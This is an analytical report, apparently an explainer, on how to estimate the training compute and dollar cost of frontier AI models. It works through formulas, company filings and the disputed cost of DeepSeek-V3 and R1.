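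If a developer trains at a single site, the size of that site sets a tighter limit. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates how many such runs the largest site could complete in a month. Twenty runs total 4.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and three months at that rate would total about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

A ceiling is most useful when a claimed run comes close to it. Each earlier GPT generation used about 100 times the compute of the one before, and Transformer estimates that a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI had 384,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, so such a run would have taken 84% of its capacity for 90 days, leaving little for customers or experiments. A year later, the same run would have taken less than a fifth of OpenAI's capacity over the same period.

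### Frontier models of 2026

Public estimates for the newest closed models are scarce. Epoch AI's table of notable models stops at September 2025. As of September 2026, Epoch AI still listed xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Other runs may have been larger, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) notes that data on closed frontier models is limited after early 2025. Epoch AI tested Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra on its own work in November 2026, but the recent studies on its *Our latest work* page include no estimate of their training compute.

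In 2025, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. It reasoned that post-training was growing so quickly that it would soon use about as much compute as pre-training, and that tripling it would then nearly triple total training compute. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without publishing the figures needed to check the prediction.

A developer's total computing capacity doesn't reveal the size of any one training run either. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure from July to September 2026 was close to $10 billion. At an assumed $2 per H100-equivalent hour, that would buy enough chip time for about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a loose ceiling about 14 times the estimate for Grok 4.

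Forum estimates fill some of the gap, but they combine several guesses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* inferred model sizes from the memory capacity of the hardware that Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's "Spud" were probably designed to run on. The commenter suggested about 10 trillion total parameters for Mythos, 6 to 7 trillion for Spud, and perhaps 800 billion active parameters for each. In a reply, a reader asked why closed models would still use about one parameter in eight per token, as GPT-4 reportedly did, when the open-weight Kimi K2 uses about one in thirty. At Kimi's ratio, Mythos would have 330 billion active parameters, and the compute estimate would fall by more than half. The number of training tokens is also a guess. With 800 billion active parameters, training on 36 trillion tokens would take 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and training on 150 trillion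 would take 7.2 × 10²⁶.

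## Turning compute into money

An analyst who has estimated a model's training compute can convert it to dollars with one more formula, but first has to decide what to count. "Training cost" can mean the price of renting chips for the final training run, the value that the developer's own chips lost during that run, or the cost of the whole development effort, with or without salaries. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated several of these amounts for GPT-4, and the lowest and highest differ by a factor of 20:

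| Meaning of "training cost" | What it covers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership cost of the final run | Value the hardware lost during the run, plus electricity | $40 million |
| Rental price of the final run | Chip-hours at cloud prices | About $80 million |
| Hardware for all development | Value the hardware lost during experiments, failed runs, fine-tuning and the final run | $90 million |
| Full development | Hardware, electricity and research staff | About $140–190 million |
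| Purchase price of the cluster | All the hardware, which the developer keeps afterwards | $800 million |

The rental figure assumes that GPT-4 was typical of the models Cottier and colleagues studied, for which cloud prices gave costs about twice as high as ownership on average. The full-development figure is $90 million divided by hardware's share of the total, which ranged from 47% to 64% across the four models they studied in detail.

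The right amount depends on the question. The rental price is roughly what a competitor would pay to repeat the run if it already knew the recipe. A company deciding whether to enter the field needs to know the cost of full development, and perhaps the price of a cluster.

### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu estimate the rental price of a final run with this formula:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

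The part in brackets is the number of operations a chip performs in an hour, so dividing by it gives GPU-hours. For pre-training and supervised fine-tuning, Denain and Wu assume 15–35% utilization and a price of $1.50–$3.00 per GPU-hour. Their utilization range is lower than Epoch AI's usual 30–50% because they assume H800 chips, which have slower links.

DeepSeek-V3 makes a good test, because DeepSeek published its GPU-hours and an analyst can pretend not to know them. By the 6ND rule, pre-training took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The cheapest case combines high utilization with a low price:

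(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 3,600) × $1.50 ≈ $4.0 million

The most expensive case combines low utilization with a high price:

(3.3 × 10²⁴) ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.15 × 3,600) × $3.00 ≈ $18.5 million

Without the hours, the estimate is roughly $4 million to $18 million, but either extreme requires two unlikely values at once. Denain and Wu therefore treat the ends of each range as the 10th and 90th percentiles of a log-normal distribution (a skewed bell curve) and draw 50,000 random combinations. For V3, the same distributions give a median of about $8.6 million and a 90% interval of $4.3 million to $17 million.

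An analyst who uses the 2.788 million GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported no longer has to guess utilization. Multiplying those hours by the price range gives a cost of $4.2 million to $8.4 million, which includes DeepSeek's own much-disputed figure of $5.6 million. The blind estimate's median was too high mainly because V3's chips reached 35% of their peak by the 6ND count, the top of the assumed range.

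Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵ operations per second for any model whose developer says the model was trained in 8-bit arithmetic, as DeepSeek did for V3. Applying that rule with the same utilization range would lower the V3 estimate to between $2.6 million and $12 million. The actual cost would still fall inside this range, but a utilization range chosen for 16-bit training makes the cost estimate for an 8-bit run too low.

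Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pre-training because the model spends much of the time generating answers, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu give its utilization as 5–20% in their main description and 1–10% in their appendix. At the logarithmic midpoint of each range, an operation in reinforcement learning costs 2.3 times as much as one in pre-training by the first range and 7 times as much by the second. If a model split its operations evenly between the two stages, reinforcement learning would account for 70–88% of the cost. The choice of range hardly matters for V3, which had very little post-training, but it could largely determine a cost estimate for a recent reasoning model.

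An analyst can quickly estimate the cost of a large pre-training run on H100s or H800s by assuming 400 trillion operations per second per chip, which such chips typically sustain. At $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, which puts Llama 3.1 405B at $53 million. The GPU-hours Meta reported, which probably include interruptions, would cost $62 million at the same price.

All these ranges are calculated as if the operation count were known. If the count is accurate only to within a factor of three, as in Epoch AI's best grade, the 90% interval for cost widens from a factor of 2 in each direction to a factor of about 3.7. For a closed model, compute is usually much more uncertain than price.

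### Owned chips, electricity and staff

Developers that own their chips use them for many models, so an analyst has to decide how much of the purchase price to charge to each. Cottier and colleagues charge a training run for the value the hardware loses during the run.

They start from what the developer paid per chip. A GPU's price covers only the chip, so they multiply it by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server, and then by 1.23 for the network that connects the servers. They next reduce this cost for the time between the chip's release and the start of training. Newer chips keep offering more computing per dollar, so they assume that older hardware loses about 28% of its value each year. After one year it is worth 72% of its original price and after five years about 20%. The charge for the run is:

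ownership cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

Dividing by 8,760 converts chip-hours to chip-years. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which the hardware is losing value when the run begins. It is slightly higher than the 28% lost over a full year because the loss slows as the value falls.

GPT-4 was trained on $800 million of hardware, but the training run cost $40 million. If the chips had been on the market for two years, the cluster was worth about $420 million when training began. A 95-day run, the middle of the range that SemiAnalysis reported, would use up 8.4% of that value, or $35 million. Electricity adds a few million more. OpenAI still had a cluster worth nearly $400 million when the run ended.

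The formula counts only hours of use, so no model's estimate includes the cost of idle chips. Cloud providers have to cover that cost and the cost of their buildings, and also make a profit, which partly explains why rental prices give higher estimates. Cottier and colleagues also leave out the cost of data center buildings, interest on loans and training data. They still recommend the ownership method for the largest models, because their developers usually own their chips or rent them at a discount under private agreements. For a small developer renting from a cloud company, the rental price gives a better estimate.

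The method is weakest for Google, which doesn't sell its TPU chips, so they have no purchase price. Cottier and colleagues made one estimate from manufacturing costs and another from the price of comparable GPUs. For the TPU v4, these were $2,203 and $12,119, and they used a figure in between, $5,176. Their $30 million estimate for Gemini Ultra depends on that choice.

Electricity is a minor part of the cost, averaging 9% of the ownership cost of a final run, compared with 44% for the chips, 29% for the rest of the servers and 17% for the network between them. A rough calculation for V3 gives a similar result. If each chip and its share of the server drew 1,450 watts, the figure Epoch AI uses for an H100, the reported hours would take about 4 million kilowatt-hours. At ten cents each, that is $400,000 before cooling, or 7% of DeepSeek's stated cost.

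Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), from the first experiments to publication. Hardware accounted for 47–64% of the total, research staff for 29–49% and energy for 2–6%. Excluding equity, which makes up much of researchers' pay, lowers the staff portion to between a fifth and a third.

These shares depend on several guesses. OpenAI credited 284 contributors for GPT-4. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a typical contributor spent 20% of their time on the model and cost $330,000 a year, which comes to about $19 million for each year of development. Their range for the time spent is 5% to 80%, so the true cost could be several times higher or lower.

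They also had to assume how much computing went into development. Using evidence about GPT-3, OPT-175B, the open research model BLOOM and Meta's computing infrastructure, they put the total at 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. Multiplying the final run's $40 million cost by 2.2, the middle of that range, gives $88 million. The $90 million figure for GPT-4's development hardware is therefore mostly the final run's cost multiplied by an assumption, and it isn't independent evidence of what OpenAI spent on experiments.

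The study's cost estimates cover models released up to the end of 2023, so its cost shares describe an earlier period. Its trend has held up fairly well. Cottier and colleagues found that the ownership cost of the largest final runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90% interval 2.0 to 2.9), and projected a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027. Extending that trend from GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023 gives about $310 million by July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, which would cost about $700 million at $2 per H100-hour. Halving this to approximate the ownership cost gives $350 million, close to the trend, although extensive reinforcement learning could have made the run more expensive.

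### Final runs as a share of development spending

Share prospectuses give better evidence of what experiments cost than a multiplier does. Denain and Wu took their spending totals for MiniMax and Z.ai from the two companies' prospectuses.

Companies pay for a model's computing before they release it, so Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to models released one quarter later:

| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
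|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | 2024 | October 2024 – September 2025 | July 2024 – June 2025 |
| Release period of the models | One quarter later | 2025 | October 2024 – September 2025 |
| Development compute spending | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Estimated cost of final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |

For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took each model's operation count from Epoch AI's database and converted it to dollars with the formula above. In each random draw, they applied the same GPU price and utilization to all models. This makes sense because one company's models probably share suppliers and engineers. With separate draws, the errors would cancel out and the total would look too certain.

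Denain and Wu estimate a median cost of $18 million for Hailuo 02, the video model behind much of MiniMax's total, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million. They defend the large figure by noting that Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025, and that companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn the most. Without the Hailuo family, the remaining share is 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This understates the share for the rest of the company, because they removed Hailuo's final runs but couldn't remove the experiments behind them from total spending.

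The published numbers for MiniMax don't match exactly. Denain and Wu put Hailuo 02 at about 40% of the company's final-run total, but the dollar figures, $18 million out of $32 million, give 56%. The discrepancy doesn't change the main conclusion. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax's other models cost about $17 million, so even if Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would still have taken slightly less than half of development compute spending.

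The spending period has a similar problem. A separate breakdown by Epoch AI, which cites the page of MiniMax's prospectus, gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. A full year can't cost less than nine months of it, so one of the two periods is probably wrong. If the nine-month figure is right, MiniMax spent more over the full year, and final runs made up less than 22.6% of that spending.

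For Z.ai, the choice of period matters because spending was rising so fast. Epoch AI's breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves $33 million of the $216 million for the second half of 2024. If the usual delay between spending and release is longer than one quarter, the matching period contains much less spending and the final runs' share is higher. However, the reported spending covers only fees to outside computing services. Counting the equipment that Z.ai owns and leases would raise total spending and lower the share.

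The results suggest that the multiplier used by Cottier and colleagues was too low, at least for these companies. Final runs made up 9.6% to 22.6% of the cost of development compute, so the total was 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of the final runs, while the highest multiplier Cottier and colleagues used was 4. But the two studies don't measure quite the same thing. Cottier and colleagues were estimating the compute that went into one model. Denain and Wu divided a company's entire research budget by the cost of its released models, so their totals also include basic research and models the company abandoned.

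The multipliers also apply to dollars, not operations. Suppose final runs take 10% of spending, and chips running experiments perform half as many operations per hour as chips in final runs. Final runs would then account for 18% of all operations, so an analyst who multiplied a model's training compute by ten to estimate its development compute would overshoot by almost a factor of two.

If followers need fewer experiments than leaders, they should spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax seems to fit, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and MiniMax's share is no longer higher than Z.ai's if Hailuo is left out. The estimates cover only three companies and have wide margins of error, so they can't settle the question.

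The two listings also give a newer check on staff costs. By Epoch AI's breakdown, staff made up 25% of MiniMax's combined spending on staff and development compute, and 28% of Z.ai's. Both are below the range Cottier and colleagues found, even though the companies' figures include pay in shares and cover employees outside research. Labor costs differ between China and the United States, so these figures don't show that the earlier estimates were wrong for OpenAI or Google.

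### Anthropic's filing as a check

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, becoming the first leading American developer of closed language models to publish its accounts. A company must file an S-1 with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts the second-quarter cost at $5.6 billion, which made compute the company's largest operating expense.

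Neither report divides the expense between training models and serving customers. The expense very likely includes both, because it is too large to cover serving alone. In the first half of 2025, the expense in the filing was twice Anthropic's revenue of $1.163 billion. Before the filing, Epoch AI had used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on development compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving, or $6.8 billion in total.

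The quarterly figures allow a rough check of Epoch AI's total. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter analysis of the filing, gives Anthropic's revenue as $376 million for the first quarter of 2025 and $4.6 billion for the year. If revenue grew steadily from the second quarter on, it reached about $2.1 billion in the fourth. Anthropic also publishes a ratio of revenue to compute costs, which it calls compute efficiency. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports a ratio of 0.69 for the fourth quarter, which implies $3.1 billion of compute costs. Adding compute costs for the first half and about $2.1 billion for the third quarter gives $7.5 billion for 2025. Epoch AI's total of $6.8 billion is about 10% lower, which is within the interpolation's possible error. Its revenue figure of $4.5 billion is close to the reported $4.6 billion.

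Outside estimates of other expenses were less accurate. Epoch AI put Anthropic's total expenses at $9.7 billion by adding revenue to a projected loss of $5.2 billion before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026), a September report on the company's prospectus, gives a 2025 operating loss of more than $8 billion, which implies expenses above $12.6 billion. The two kinds of loss include different expenses, and Epoch AI had warned that its Anthropic figures were speculative because it didn't know the accounting behind them. Most of the $3 billion gap must come from expenses other than compute.

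The filing therefore supports the outside estimate of Anthropic's total compute spending, but the total can't confirm how much went to development. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, criticize the company for omitting the number of tokens its models processed and the cost per token. With both figures, an outsider could calculate the cost of serving and subtract it from the total.

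A profit margin on serving would also show the split. Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, connects the filing with a margin of 85%. If this is the share of all revenue left after the cost of serving customers, serving took about $1.7 billion of the $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and training and research took the other $3.9 billion. But the calculation would be wrong if the margin covers only a single product or type of customer. Compute efficiency can't be used instead, because it compares revenue with the cost of all computing, including research on models that hadn't yet earned anything. It rose to 2.08 in that quarter, which means that revenue was about twice that cost.

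Later filings will be harder to convert into operations. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs rose by 77%, to about $9.9 billion. Strauss and O'Reilly report that $5 billion of the quarter's costs went to short-term computing at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. An analyst who assumed a constant price per GPU-hour would overestimate how much computing the company added. Anthropic is also moving from buying cloud services to leasing equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom. It records cloud services as an expense when the capacity becomes available, whereas accountants treat these leases more like purchases and spread the cost over time. The same amount of computing could therefore appear as a different expense in a different quarter.

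Even a complete breakdown of Anthropic's compute spending into training and serving wouldn't show what any one model cost. Most of its models were reportedly trained with no more than 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour and the usual pre-training speed, that much compute costs about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If heavy reinforcement learning tripled the cost, it would still be under 5%.

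## What DeepSeek-V3 cost

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. The company defined that figure narrowly, but in January 2025 many investors and journalists took it for the cost of building a rival to OpenAI. Critics responded with figures of their own, most of which measured something different from DeepSeek's.

### The price DeepSeek gave

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, DeepSeek took its 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours, which pass the check against the operation count, and assumed a rental price of $2 each:

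2,788,000 × $2 = $5,576,000

Pre-training accounts for $5.328 million of this, training on longer sequences for $238,000 and post-training for $10,000. DeepSeek added that the total covers only V3's official training, not earlier research or ablation experiments, in which developers train a model with and without some feature to see whether it helps. The total also leaves out salaries and data.

An analyst can estimate the cost of some of the excluded experiments, because DeepSeek described them in the same report. It tested three features of V3: predicting more than one token ahead, a method of keeping the experts evenly loaded, and 8-bit arithmetic. For each feature, it trained a pair of models at each of two sizes. The larger models had about 21 billion active parameters and trained on 540 to 900 billion tokens each. The smaller ones had 2.4 billion and trained on 1.33 trillion. By the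 6ND rule, the twelve runs took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, assuming that no comparison reused a run from another. That is nearly a fifth of V3's pre-training compute, or about $1 million at the same cost per operation. DeepSeek probably ran many more experiments than it published.

The official run seems to contain little wasted work. DeepSeek reported that it never had to go back to an earlier saved version of the model and repeat part of the training.

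### How it became "the cost of DeepSeek"

DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024. Its training cost became famous only after January 20, 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks. According to 虎嗅's *Deepseek，慌啥子嘛* (2026), the most common version of the story was that DeepSeek had spent only about $6 million to train a model that could match OpenAI's. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, erasing nearly $600 billion of market value. Shares in the chip companies TSMC and Broadcom fell too.

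By then people had changed the claim in two ways. First, they had attributed V3's cost to R1, although DeepSeek's January paper on R1 gave no cost. 404 Media, for example, wrote that R1 almost certainly cost much more than DeepSeek's paper claimed, partly because R1 built on V3, but the published figure was for V3. Second, they had treated the cost of one training run as the cost of the whole effort, and compared it with the billions of dollars that American companies spend on everything they do.

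The fall in Nvidia's shares made sense only if cheap training runs meant that developers would buy fewer chips. The cost of a final run is weak evidence of how many chips developers will buy, because they also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

### What the critics measured

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by SemiAnalysis, called the $6 million headline figure wrong and compared it to mistaking one part of a product's bill of materials for the full cost. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought 10,000 A100s in 2021, and the two companies still shared chips. Patel and colleagues believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and that these included about 10,000 H800s and about 10,000 H100s. They thought the rest were mostly H20s, which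 have less computing power and which Nvidia could still sell in China, but it isn't clear how many had arrived. They estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion and that operating them cost $944 million.

High-Flyer and DeepSeek used these chips for trading, research and serving users as well as for training. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, about 4% of the total, for less than two months.

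The $1.6 billion is therefore compatible with DeepSeek's $5.576 million. Spread over 50,000 chips, it comes to $32,000 per chip, including the rest of the server. The ownership formula from the previous section, with no reduction for the age of the chips, then gives the value that the hardware lost during V3's training:

$32,000 × 2,788,000 ÷ 8,760 × 0.32 ≈ $3.3 million

Electricity adds about $400,000. If SemiAnalysis was right about the hardware, the run cost DeepSeek less than the rental price it published. DatacenterDynamics called the published price imprecise because DeepSeek hadn't rented its servers and had trained other models too. Not renting suggests that the price was too high for the run, and the other models suggest that it was too low for the whole project.

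The $6 million covers all three training stages, not only pre-training as Patel and colleagues said. They also said it left out the cost of owning the hardware, but a normal rental price has to cover the owner's hardware and electricity. They were right that it leaves out research. According to them, V3's memory-saving attention design alone took a team several months to develop. They gave their chip count only as a belief, and were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

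In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the $6 million figure but objected to the popular comparison with billions of dollars. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei ran a competitor and was arguing for limits on chip sales to China, but unlike outsiders, he knew what the model had cost.

Amodei then argued that V3's low cost was normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, so by early 2025 a model as good as Sonnet should have been three to four times cheaper to train. He also judged that V3 was worse than Sonnet by enough to roughly halve the expected cost again. Together these estimates give a factor of about eight, so V3 would be on trend if it cost an eighth as much as Sonnet.

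Amodei concluded that V3 was on trend at best, which implies that Sonnet cost no more than about $45 million. Epoch AI's estimate of Sonnet's compute, based on its test scores, implies a cost of about $50 million, which is consistent with that limit given the method's errors. But Amodei's conclusion depends heavily on his two guesses. His own team estimated in 2020 that better algorithms cut costs by a factor of 1.68 a year. At that rate, a year of progress and his factor of two would make V3 only 3.4 times cheaper than Sonnet. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was 5.4 times cheaper, well ahead of that trend. The factor of two also doesn't apply if V3 was as good as Sonnet.

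Amodei separately claimed that DeepSeek's total spending as a company was "not vastly different" from that of American AI companies. He based this on the 50,000 chips reported by SemiAnalysis, which he valued at about $1 billion, so his figure doesn't independently confirm theirs. His figure is probably lower than their $1.6 billion because he priced only the chips, while they priced whole servers.

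In the same analysis that found DeepSeek's GPU-hours plausible, Epoch AI estimated that turning V3 into R1 had cost about $1 million.

The figures in the dispute, side by side:

| Figure | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $5.576 million | DeepSeek | Renting chips for V3's final training run |
| About $1 million | Epoch AI | Renting chips for the extra training that produced R1 |
| A few tens of millions | Amodei | Training Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
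| Over $500 million | Patel and colleagues | Hardware bought over the company's history |
| About $1 billion | Amodei | Buying 50,000 Hopper chips |
| About $1.6 billion | Patel and colleagues | Buying the servers DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer |
| $944 million | Patel and colleagues | Operating those servers |

Only the first row is a cost of training V3, and none of the others gives the cost of developing it.

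### A rough figure for development

Final training runs took between 9.6% and 22.6% of development compute spending at the three companies Denain and Wu studied. If the same shares applied to V3, its development compute would have cost:

$5.576 million ÷ 0.226 ≈ $25 million

$5.576 million ÷ 0.096 ≈ $58 million

This is only an illustration, because applying a company-wide share to one model assumes that the model needed an average amount of research. V3 was only one of the models DeepSeek developed in 2024, and it reused designs that the company had already tested and paid for in V2. An analyst could charge that earlier work to V2, V3 or both. DeepSeek may also have run more or fewer experiments per model than the other companies did.

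*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as a typical example of reducing training to a single price. Its developers reported elapsed time instead, and their account shows how much work such a price can exclude. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates (the setting that controls how much each step changes the parameters), running each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. The four runs took about 37,000 GPU-hours. If they kept only one, a count of the final training would include about 9,200 of those hours.

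Staff costs would add to the $25–58 million. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had about 150 employees in early 2025. Even at an assumed average of $100,000 each, they would have cost $15 million a year, almost three times the cost of V3's final training run.

According to 虎嗅, American investors discussing DeepSeek on podcasts in early 2025 thought the true cost might be much higher, at hundreds of millions of dollars. If the total were $300 million, V3's final run would have been less than 2% of it, a far smaller share than at any of the three companies. A total that large is easier to explain if it includes buying hardware that DeepSeek went on using for other models.

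### The $294,000 for R1

DeepSeek first put a price on R1 in September 2025, when the journal Nature published a revised version of the R1 paper. The price was $294,000. Press accounts tied it to 512 H800s running for 80 hours, but at $2 per GPU-hour that comes to only about $82,000. The paper's supplement accounts for the rest:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
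| Creating fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Before R1, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from V3's base model using reinforcement learning alone, which took 198 hours on 512 chips. DeepSeek then cleaned up some of R1-Zero's answers and used them to train R1.

The $294,000 excludes the pre-training of V3, which R1 depended on. Adding V3's full price gives $5.87 million, so "$6 million for R1" was about right as a price for the final training of both models. That total still excludes experiments. DeepSeek wrote in the supplement that it first tried the method on a 30-billion-parameter model using A100s.

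Both prices may also leave out the cost of training the R1-series model that supplied some of V3's post-training examples. DeepSeek reported 5,000 GPU-hours for V3's post-training, which can't include training that model if it took anything like 147,000 hours. The R1 price covers models built on V3's base, so it may not include this earlier model either.

With R1's hours published, it is possible to check Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million, which was 3.4 times too high. Epoch AI had read the number of training steps and the average answer length from graphs in the January paper. It took the number of questions per step and answers per question from DeepSeek's earlier work, and counted 8 operations per active parameter for each token:

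8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens × 37 billion × 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

Epoch AI estimated that this cost about $1 million, assuming the same utilization as in V3's pre-training. A second round of reinforcement learning could have doubled the cost, and fewer questions could have halved it, so Epoch AI kept $1 million as its estimate for all of R1.

Epoch AI's cost estimate for R1-Zero was right to within a factor of four because it overestimated both the number of operations and how efficiently the chips ran, and these errors partly canceled out. According to the Nature paper, DeepSeek used 32 questions per step and 16 answers per question, or 512 answers per step, whereas Epoch AI had assumed 65,536. Even with the 10,400 steps that DeepSeek reported, Epoch AI's operation count was probably dozens of times too high. Assuming 4,000 tokens per answer, training reached only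 about 2% of the chips' 16-bit peak. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because answers grew longer late in training, but still near the bottom of the 1–10% range that Denain and Wu give for reinforcement learning in their appendix. Epoch AI had considered utilization of around 5% and thought it unrealistic.

The R1 figures also count against one of SemiAnalysis's arguments. Patel and colleagues had claimed that DeepSeek left R1's compute out of the January paper because it would have revealed more chips than DeepSeek had implied it had. DeepSeek later said that training R1 took a quarter as many chips as training V3.

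### What DeepSeek has disclosed since

DeepSeek released its next generation of models, V4, in April 2026. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) gives 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion training tokens for V4-Pro, and 13 billion and 32 trillion for the smaller V4-Flash. By the 6ND rule, pre-training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Pro and 2.5 × 10²⁴ for Flash. At the prices and utilization rates used in the blind estimate for V3, pre-training cost about $25 million for Pro (90% interval $13 million to $50 million) and about $6.5 million for Flash ($3.3 million to $13 million). The cost estimates assume H800s and 16-bit peak speeds, so if DeepSeek used different hardware, the actual costs could fall outside these intervals.

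V4's cost is also harder to estimate than V3's because its training was less stable. DeepSeek describes sudden jumps in the loss, which it at first handled by going back to an earlier version of the model. Any repeated training adds GPU-hours without adding to the token count. One of the remedies also made training take about 20% longer while it was in use.

Post-training has also changed. DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, each with its own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then distilled them into a single model. DeepSeek needed the specialists to make the released model, so an analyst who leaves them out of the "final training run" could miss a large part of the cost.

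Press reports give figures for the whole company. The Information's *DeepSeek's Revenue Reaches $70 Million as of July, Tenfold Jump from 2025* cites two people with knowledge of DeepSeek's finances, who said revenue was 475 million yuan ($70.7 million) from January to July 2026. According to 张's *报道：DeepSeek前七个月营收4.75亿元、同比增长10倍，API毛利率达82.9%*, which draws on the same report and on Bloomberg, DeepSeek spent about 11 billion yuan ($1.6 billion) on AI infrastructure in those seven months, including rented servers and purchased chips. It spent about 1.2 billion yuan ($180 million) in all of 2025. The company lost 715 million yuan in the seven months and 935 million yuan in 2025. DeepSeek did not comment.

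The infrastructure figure of 11 billion yuan happens to match SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion, but that was an estimate of hardware DeepSeek already had access to by early 2025. The text of 黄 (2026), *冲刺IPO的DeepSeek并不缺钱*, gives the right year for the 11 billion yuan, but the summary above the article puts it in 2025. Using that date would make DeepSeek's 2025 spending about nine times too high.

Most of the 11 billion yuan can't have been the cost of training V4 either. The company's expenses for January to July 2026, estimated by adding its loss to its revenue, were only about 1.2 billion yuan. DeepSeek must have recorded most of the infrastructure spending as an asset or a prepayment, for computing it would use later.

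The same calculation for 2025 gives about 980 million yuan, or $146 million, for everything from salaries to computing. That is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's hardware estimate. Servers worth $1.6 billion, written off over five years, would cost $320 million a year, more than twice DeepSeek's total. Either High-Flyer carries most of the cost in its own accounts, or DeepSeek had much less hardware than SemiAnalysis estimated.

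Amodei's claim that DeepSeek's total spending was close to that of American companies also looks weak for 2025. DeepSeek's infrastructure spending that year was $180 million, while Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost $2.3 billion in the first half alone. However, DeepSeek could still use chips it had bought earlier, and Amodei expected the gap to grow. His argument that cheaper training leads companies to spend more has held up better, since DeepSeek spent about nine times as much on infrastructure in seven months of 2026 as in all of 2025.

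DeepSeek's fundraising has revealed little about training costs. 金融界's *DeepSeek据报筹备科创板IPO，中信已入场尽调* (2026) reports that the company raised about $7.4 billion in June. The 31 investors in a second round appeared in China's company register in November, but the register doesn't record spending on computing. The size of that round is uncertain, since 虎嗅 puts it at 100 billion yuan and The Information's *DeepSeek's Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* puts it at the equivalent of about 50 billion. The higher number is probably the total for both rounds.

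A stock market listing could reveal much more. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026) relays a Reuters report that DeepSeek has hired a bank to prepare the listing. According to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek传筹备IPO，中国AI头部公司融资狂飙*, the company planned to finish its financial reports by the end of December 2026 and apply soon afterwards. Chinese prospectuses normally cover three financial years, so this one should include 2024, when DeepSeek trained V3. An analyst could then compare the cost of V3's final training run with DeepSeek's actual research spending, provided the accounts include the chips DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer.

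### How much is settled

The $5.576 million is the number of GPU-hours used in V3's final training, multiplied by an assumed price per GPU-hour. That much is well established, but the number of hours is still DeepSeek's own figure.

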